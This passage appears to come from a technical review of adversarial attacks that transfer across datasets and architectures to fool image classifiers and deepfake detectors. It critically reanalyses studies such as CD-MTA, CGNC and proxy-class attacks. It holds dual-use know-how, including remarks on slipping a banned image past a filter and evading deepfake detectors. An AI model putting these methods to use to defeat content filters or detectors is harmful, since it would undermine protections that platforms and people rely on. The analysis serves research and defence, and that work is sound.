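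The effect of the data source is less certain. Alecci and colleagues compare attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction, using the most imbalanced training sets. For cats and dogs, the distributions of success rates are nearly the same in both directions. For men and women, models trained on Google images were easier to fool, but they were also less accurate before the attack. Since the attacker and target use different search engines in both directions, this comparison can't show how much a mismatch reduces the attacks' success. Measuring that would require comparing attacks from Bing models on other Bing models with attacks from Bing models on Google models, keeping the architecture and balance fixed.

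The researchers measured the effect of class balance on attacks against a classifier that tells men from women. When the target's training set was 20% men and 80% women, attacks on images of men succeeded whatever the balance of the source model's data, but changing the prediction for images of women was extremely hard. Much of this difference probably comes from the target's bias towards answering "woman", the larger class. That bias would help the attacker on images of men and hinder them on images of women even if both models' training sets had the same balance.

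Alecci and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better on the hardest task, telling men from women, and suggest that less accurate models are more vulnerable. Their way of counting successes may exaggerate this effect. They attacked only images that the source model had classified correctly, but the target model may have misclassified some of them even without an attack, and those would count as successes. The models that classified men and women had F1 scores (a measure that combines two kinds of error) between 0.82 and 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for bikes and motorbikes.

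### One try, ten tries and forty

Repeated attempts can hide the effect of a domain mismatch. *NAT* reports that average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft falls from 40.94% with one altered version of each image to 17.97% with ten and 12.38% with forty. Each version comes from a different generator, and the attack succeeds if any one of them is misclassified.

The additional versions help less than expected. If every generator succeeded as often as the first, and their failures were independent, two versions would reduce accuracy to about 17% (0.4094 squared) and ten would reduce it to almost zero. In the experiment, ten versions reduced accuracy slightly less than two independent ones would have. The later generators are probably weaker than the first, and many images also seem to resist most of the patterns.

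The forty generators are built from source data, so the attacker can prepare them all in advance. The attack leaves the source-only setting when the attacker uses the target's response to decide whether to try again, because each response reveals something about the target. If generator 17 fools a bird classifier on the first few photographs after the other generators have failed, for example, the attacker can start with generator 17 on the next photograph. The attacker has then in effect used queries to adapt the attack to an unknown domain.

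An attacker could do without feedback by submitting all forty versions at once. This might work for someone who wants to get one copy of a banned image past a filter and doesn't mind if the filter catches the other 39. It would still break the rule of one submission per image, and the owner might notice forty near-identical uploads. A fair comparison would give every competing attack the same number of submissions, for instance by training several generators with different random seeds.

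### Deepfake detectors and adversarial training

Detectors of synthetic images are often used on unfamiliar data, because new methods of making fakes keep appearing. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested five detectors of deepfakes, which are images in which AI has altered or generated a person's face. They trained the detectors on FaceForensics++, a dataset of real faces and fakes made by four methods. With a budget of 9, they then attacked images from this dataset and from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes were made by a different face-swapping method.

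The researchers used three attacks: PGD; the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM); and FPBA, which attacks both pixels and frequencies. They also retrained the detectors on a training set in which 20% of the examples were adversarial. In the table, the number before each arrow is the attack's success rate against the original detectors, and the number after it is the rate against detectors retrained on examples from the same attack.

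| Attack | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, different architecture | Celeb-DF-V2, same architecture | Celeb-DF-V2, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% → 20.2% | 89.8% → 34.2% | 65.1% → 58.4% | 66.7% → 59.9% |
| FGSM | 71.7% → 31.5% | 56.5% → 37.1% | 48.4% → 66.1% | 49.2% → 66.0% |
| FPBA | 85.8% → 28.6% | 59.9% → 44.3% | 45.5% → 47.5% | 51.5% → 51.7% |

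Before retraining, the attacks were much less successful on Celeb-DF-V2, but still fooled the detectors on roughly half the images or more. The source models and the detectors were both trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from another dataset. The experiment therefore does not support Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker doesn't need access to the defender's data distribution.

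The success rates on Celeb-DF-V2 also include images that the detectors would have got wrong without an attack. Without an attack, the detectors' average AUC was 79.8% on this dataset, compared with 95.4% on FaceForensics++. (The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image.) These errors may be why a different architecture didn't weaken the attacks on Celeb-DF-V2, although it clearly weakened them on FaceForensics++.

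Adversarial training helped substantially on the dataset used for training, but much less on Celeb-DF-V2, where PGD's success rate fell by about 7 points, FPBA's hardly changed and FGSM's rose by about 17. Adding examples made with several architectures reduced the harm from FGSM training, but the success rates were still higher than before retraining, at 58.8% with the same architecture and 55.7% with a different one.

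Error rates were larger after FGSM training, even though the AUC on clean images rose from 79.8% to 82.5% on Celeb-DF-V2. The AUC measures only how well a detector ranks images, so it can rise while the detector makes more mistakes, if the detector's scores shift relative to the threshold for calling an image fake. Reporting error rates on clean images at that threshold would show whether retraining made the detectors more sensitive to the attack.

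The success rates on FaceForensics++ probably make the defence look stronger than it is, because the researchers computed the attacks on the original detectors and reused them against the retrained ones. An attacker with access to a retrained detector could compute new perturbations for it. The poor results on Celeb-DF-V2 do not depend on this advantage for the defender, so an owner who expects images from new sources should test adversarial training on such images before relying on it.

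### Which differences cost the attacker most

The nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers of Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest comparison of domain with architecture, because every dataset appears with the same three architectures. With VGG-16 as the source model, the basic attack leaves an average accuracy of 33.8% on the ResNet-50 classifiers, 58.4% on SE-ResNet101 and 61.1% on SENet154. Averaged by dataset, accuracy is 45.4% for aircraft, 47.9% for birds and 59.9% for cars. The range is 27 points across architectures and 15 points across datasets. With DenseNet-169 as the source model, the ranges are 28 and 11 points.

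The three datasets are rather similar, however, since all contain large photographs divided into fine categories. *NAT* reports results for a bigger change of architecture. Its best-ranked generator changed the predictions of convolutional ImageNet networks on 84.0% of images, but those of ImageNet transformers on only 25.0%. For the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, which are convolutional, the fooling rate must lie between about 50% and 68% if their clean accuracy was the 90.85% that Zhang and colleagues report. Switching to a transformer within ImageNet therefore weakened the attack more than switching to new domains with convolutional targets. *NAT* chose the generator by its success against DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, which may have widened the gap.

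A difference in how fine-grained two models' labels are can also matter more than a difference in their training images. The clearest evidence is from the tests of Inkawhich and colleagues, where a source model with similar broad labels and no shared images did better than one trained on all the target's images under narrower labels. Both tests used the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the result.

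The small loss on house numbers (SVHN) suggests that a change in image content can still weaken the attack a great deal. However, SVHN was tested with only one classifier, so that classifier's robustness could come from the digits, the training or the network. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers were pre-trained on ImageNet, which may have made those domains look closer to ImageNet than they are.

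To isolate the effect of domain, researchers could attack one fixed target with several source models of the same architecture, each trained from random weights on a different domain. The source datasets would need the same number of images and the same number of classes, and the attacker's settings would have to stay the same. Repeating the test with a second target architecture would show whether the ranking of source domains by attack success depends on the network under attack.

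## Forcing a chosen class when the two domains share no labels

An untargeted attack on the bird classifier succeeds if the prediction changes to any of the other 199 species, so the attacker only has to disrupt features that the classifier uses. A targeted attack must also make the classifier predict one particular species, such as the cerulean warbler. VGG-16 has no output for that species, so the attacker can't directly raise its score.

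### Describing the goal class

A source-only attacker doesn't know the target's label list and therefore can't even choose a goal class. Every targeted attack in this setting needs some extra information about the goal. If z is that information, the attack map takes two inputs and succeeds when

f_t(M(x_t, z)) = y*, subject to ‖M(x_t, z) − x_t‖∞ ≤ ε

For instance, z could be the name of the goal class, a source class that resembles it, or a picture. The attacker can still fix M in advance and supply z later.

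An attack that ignored z would sometimes reach the goal class by chance. Suppose the target has K classes and researchers test each image equally often with every goal except its correct class. If the target misclassifies a share e of the altered images, each error matches one of the K − 1 goals, so the attack's success rate is e/(K − 1). With ten classes, this rate is 5% if the target misclassifies 45% of the images, and at most 11.1% if it misclassifies all of them.

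If the researchers also count images that already belong to the goal class, a blind attack scores 1/K, or 10% with ten classes, even if it never changes a prediction. Both levels are averages over all goals, and the level for a single goal may be higher or lower because classifiers give some wrong answers more often than others.

### Related source classes as proxies

An attacker can use a related source class, called a proxy, in place of the goal class. For example, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, make a classifier label images "snake" by giving them the features of lizards.

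To find proxies, the attacker builds a class correspondence matrix by sending unaltered images from each source class to the target classifier and recording the labels it returns. If the classifier labels 70 of 100 lizard photographs "snake", the entry for lizard and snake is 0.7, and lizards are a promising proxy for snakes.

Inkawhich and colleagues acknowledge that this step requires outputs from the target classifier. The attacker needs only the predicted labels and sends no altered images at this stage. The researchers call the number of queries small, but in their largest test they used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They do not test how few would be enough.

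Once the attacker has a proxy, the attack itself uses only source models. Inkawhich and colleagues compare an attack on the output layer with a feature attack. For the feature attack, they train auxiliary classifiers that estimate, from the features at an inner layer l, the probability that an image shows the proxy class. The attack then maximises the average over several layers of

p(proxy | f_l(x′)) + η‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

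Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and f_l(x) is the features of x at layer l. The last term rewards moving away from the original features, but η is only 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, so it probably has little effect. The researchers chose the layers by attacking one source model with another, without using target results.

Three tests use a budget of 16. The first two use 30 broad classes, each made by merging five ImageNet classes. The source models are trained on 15 of these broad classes and six target classifiers on the other 15. In Test 1, both sides have dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In Test 2, all the dogs are on the source side, and all the cats and road vehicles are on the target side. In Test 3, the attacker uses ImageNet networks against three classifiers for Places365, a dataset with 365 scene classes, about ten of which are also in ImageNet.

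The table averages the published results over pairs of a goal class and a proxy. The target had classified all the attacked images correctly before the attack.

| Test | Pairs | Any error, feature attack | Goal class, feature attack | Range across pairs | Goal class, output-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 11 | 63.5% | 32.5% | 2.1–69.2% | 7.3% |
| Test 2 | 10 | 54.5% | 21.1% | 5.6–44.8% | 5.2% |
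| Places365, class in both label sets | 8 | 88.8% | 43.7% | 20.9–80.8% | 3.1% |
| Places365, related classes only | 12 | 83.7% | 26.4% | 6.6–59.5% | 2.3% |

At the error rates in the last two rows, a blind attack would succeed only about 0.2% of the time, so the feature attack clearly has some control over the prediction. In the first two tests, a blind attack would succeed about 4% of the time. The comparison is only approximate because the researchers selected pairs with strong correspondences, and the averages would probably be lower for pairs chosen at random.

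Even a strong correspondence does not guarantee success. In Test 1, with small vehicles as the proxy, the attack made the classifier answer "large vehicle" on 65.3% of images, but with boats it did so on only 2.1%. The boat version still caused errors on 59.9% of images, though rarely the chosen one. The highest average, 69.2%, is for dogs, where the researchers counted either of two dog classes as a success.

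The attack's success also depends on the starting image. With lizards as the proxy, the attack made the targets classify 84% of monkey images as "snake", but only 32% of clothing images. An attacker who can choose the starting image could use this to succeed more often.

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that an attentive attacker could guess many of the proxies without queries. This seems plausible for snakes and lizards, but less so for the goal class "fungus" in Test 2, where crabs were a slightly better proxy than fruit. The researchers selected all their pairs from matrices, so the results don't show how well a guessing attacker would do overall.

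As tested, the attack adds to the threat model the assumption that the attacker knows the target's label list and its predicted labels for unaltered source images. If the attacker guesses the proxy instead, the only added assumption is that they know the name of the goal class. An attacker with query access may want to use it for more than building the matrix. In eight of the pairs from Tests 1 and 2, following the feature attack with up to 1,000 queries per image raised success to between 76% and 89%, compared with 17% to 43% for queries alone.

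### The charge of data leakage

Gonçalves and colleagues say that five earlier papers on targeted attacks suffer from data leakage because their training loss comes from a classifier already trained on the target dataset.

The criticism is largely correct for one of the criticized papers, *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024). Its attack, CGNC, uses a description of the goal class in words. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, converts a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion" into a list of numbers, which the generator uses to shape the perturbation.

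Fang and colleagues claim to test a cross-domain setting in which attackers "do not know anything about the data distribution" of the target's training set. They trained generators on comics or on MS-COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and attacked images from the same collections. But the target, VGG-16, and the source model, ResNet-152, were both trained on ImageNet. The generators' training loss depends on the source model's output for the goal class, so the source model must already have learned that class.

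Gonçalves and colleagues overstate the attacker's access when they add that CGNC uses all the images of the unknown dataset to learn the goal classes. In the cross-domain test, the generator trained on comics or MS-COCO photographs, and text prompts specified its goal classes. Its knowledge of ImageNet came from the source model and perhaps also from CLIP, which had been trained on a very large collection of images and captions. The test therefore fits an ordinary transfer attack within one domain, except that the generator trained on images from another domain.

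*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021), another accused paper, does use target data, but it openly assumes access to images of the goal class. It uses 1,300 ImageNet training images per class. It calls the images to be altered the "source domain" and the images of the goal class the "target domain", so neither term refers to what the attacked classifier learned. The attacker doesn't know that classifier's architecture, and in one setting has a source model trained without labels, but can still obtain images from the classifier's dataset.

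Naseer and colleagues claim that the generator can learn from images of a different kind, and their results support this. With ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 16, generators trained on paintings made DenseNet-121 predict the goal class on 84.76% of images, compared with 81.64% for generators trained on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 had both been trained on ImageNet.

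Gonçalves and colleagues also write that cross-domain attacks were previously possible only in untargeted form. They do not discuss the proxy attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, which had forced chosen classes across datasets four years earlier, though it used queries. Shared pre-training is another indirect route to the target. For example, in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker and the owner have different datasets, but the attacked classifiers are built on pre-trained encoders.

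### One example image of the goal class

In place of a label, Gonçalves and colleagues describe the goal class with a single example image. The generator in their attack, CD-MTA, takes the image to be altered and the example, and combines the features of both at matching positions. The main part of its training loss is

1 − cos(f_l(x′), f_l(z))

Here z is the example image, x′ the altered image and f_l a middle layer of the source model. This loss makes the altered image's features more similar to those of the example, whereas Zhang and colleagues' untargeted generator makes them less similar to the original image's. Neither objective requires labels. A smaller term in the loss compares the two images' features in the generator's own encoder.

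The researchers trained the generator on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and then applied it to other datasets without further training. On a bird dataset, the generator might receive a photograph of a gull and an example photograph of a cerulean warbler.

Under the strict definition of a source-only attacker, that example is target data. In the experiments, it comes from the target dataset's evaluation set and the attacker knows that it shows the goal class, so it is a labelled sample from the target distribution.

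Gonçalves and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of face recognition. Someone who wants to impersonate a user knows who that user is and can obtain a photograph of them. The photograph need not come from the training data, because a useful system must recognise new pictures of its users. This argument is good for faces and would also work for a bird species whose name the attacker knows. It is weaker for a private classifier with unknown classes, since the attacker might not know what to photograph.

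A picture found elsewhere might also work less well than one from the target dataset. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) tests a similar substitution on models that match images with text. For targets in ImageNet, it uses example images of 16 shared classes from Caltech-256, another photograph collection. Both attacks it compares mostly became weaker, though the one that averaged over several examples weakened less. Gonçalves and colleagues do not test CD-MTA with examples from outside the target dataset, so their success rates may be somewhat higher than an attacker who has to search the internet would achieve.

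The attacker needs one labelled example for each class they want to force. An attacker who wants to be able to make the classifier output any of the 200 bird species therefore needs 200 labelled photographs. That is a small dataset from the target domain, so this attacker is closer to a no-box attacker than to a source-only one.

CD-MTA therefore fits a threat model in which the attacker fixes M using only source knowledge and then receives one example of the goal class with each image. The attacker sends no queries and doesn't need the label list. If the target labels the example correctly, the attacker doesn't need the name of the goal class either, because the attack succeeds when the altered image gets the same label as the example.

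### Success rates compared with chance

The table gives the success rates of CD-MTA and two earlier attacks at a budget of 16, with DenseNet-121 as the source model. GAKer also takes an example image but processes it with the source classifier. The ranges for birds, cars and aircraft cover three target architectures. The third column is the highest rate a blind attack could reach if every image started outside the goal class.

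| Target dataset | Classes | Highest blind rate | CD-MTA | CGNC | GAKer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 0.5% | 10.8–12.8% | 0.5% | 1.2–1.6% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 12.4–18.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 1.0% | 13.0–20.2% | 1.7–1.8% | 0.9–1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.1% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 4.8% |
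| SVHN | 10 | 11.1% | 15.7% | 9.8% | 2.8% |

On birds, cars and aircraft, CD-MTA forces the chosen class on about 11% to 20% of images, at least ten times the rate expected by chance. The earlier attacks succeed on less than 2%. An attacker can therefore force a chosen class in an unfamiliar domain, though most attempts fail.

The results on the coarse-grained datasets are less impressive. CD-MTA's success rate is clearly above chance on SVHN and, though low, on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it reached 13.1% with VGG-19 as the source model and 11.8% with ResNet-50, slightly more than any blind attack could, but its 9.0% with DenseNet-121 could be due to chance. On STL-10, a blind attack that caused errors on 60% of images would match CD-MTA's 6.7%. Gonçalves and colleagues do not report total error rates for these tests, so the STL-10 results don't show that CD-MTA had any control over the predicted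 class.

The comparison with CGNC is doubtful. On every dataset except aircraft, its rates are close to 1/K, the score a blind attack gets when the test includes images that already belong to the goal class. Gonçalves and colleagues say they always paired images from different classes. Under that rule, a blind attack could reach 9.8% on SVHN only by causing errors on 88% of images. That seems unlikely, because Zhang and colleagues' basic attack left this classifier 90.44% accurate at a smaller budget. Gonçalves and colleagues may therefore have scored CGNC differently. If so, CGNC's apparent leads over CD-MTA on STL-10 and over GAKer on the ten-class datasets mean nothing.

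A separate experiment suggests why the earlier attacks fail on new classes. Gonçalves and colleagues took generators trained on 200 ImageNet classes and gave them targets from the other 800. About 30% of the misclassifications under CGNC and GAKer fell into the 200 training classes, compared with about 20% under random noise. CD-MTA was close to the noise level, so it seems less tied to its training classes.

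In the same ImageNet setting, CD-MTA with DenseNet-121 as the source model reached the goal class on 29% to 49% of images against VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, well above its rates on birds, cars and aircraft. But DenseNet-121 had been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the 800 that were new to the generator. The ImageNet test therefore contains a milder form of the leakage that Gonçalves and colleagues criticise, and only the tests on other datasets fit their cross-domain claim.

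A classifier that is easy to push into errors isn't necessarily easy to force into a chosen class. With VGG-19 as the source model, CD-MTA succeeded on 10.8% to 16.6% of images against the SENet154 classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, but on only 4.8% to 6.4% against those built on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attack from VGG-16 did far more damage to the ResNet-50 classifiers than to the SENet154 ones. The two studies use different budgets and attacks, so the reversal needs a controlled test, but an owner shouldn't take resistance to untargeted attacks as evidence of resistance to targeted ones.
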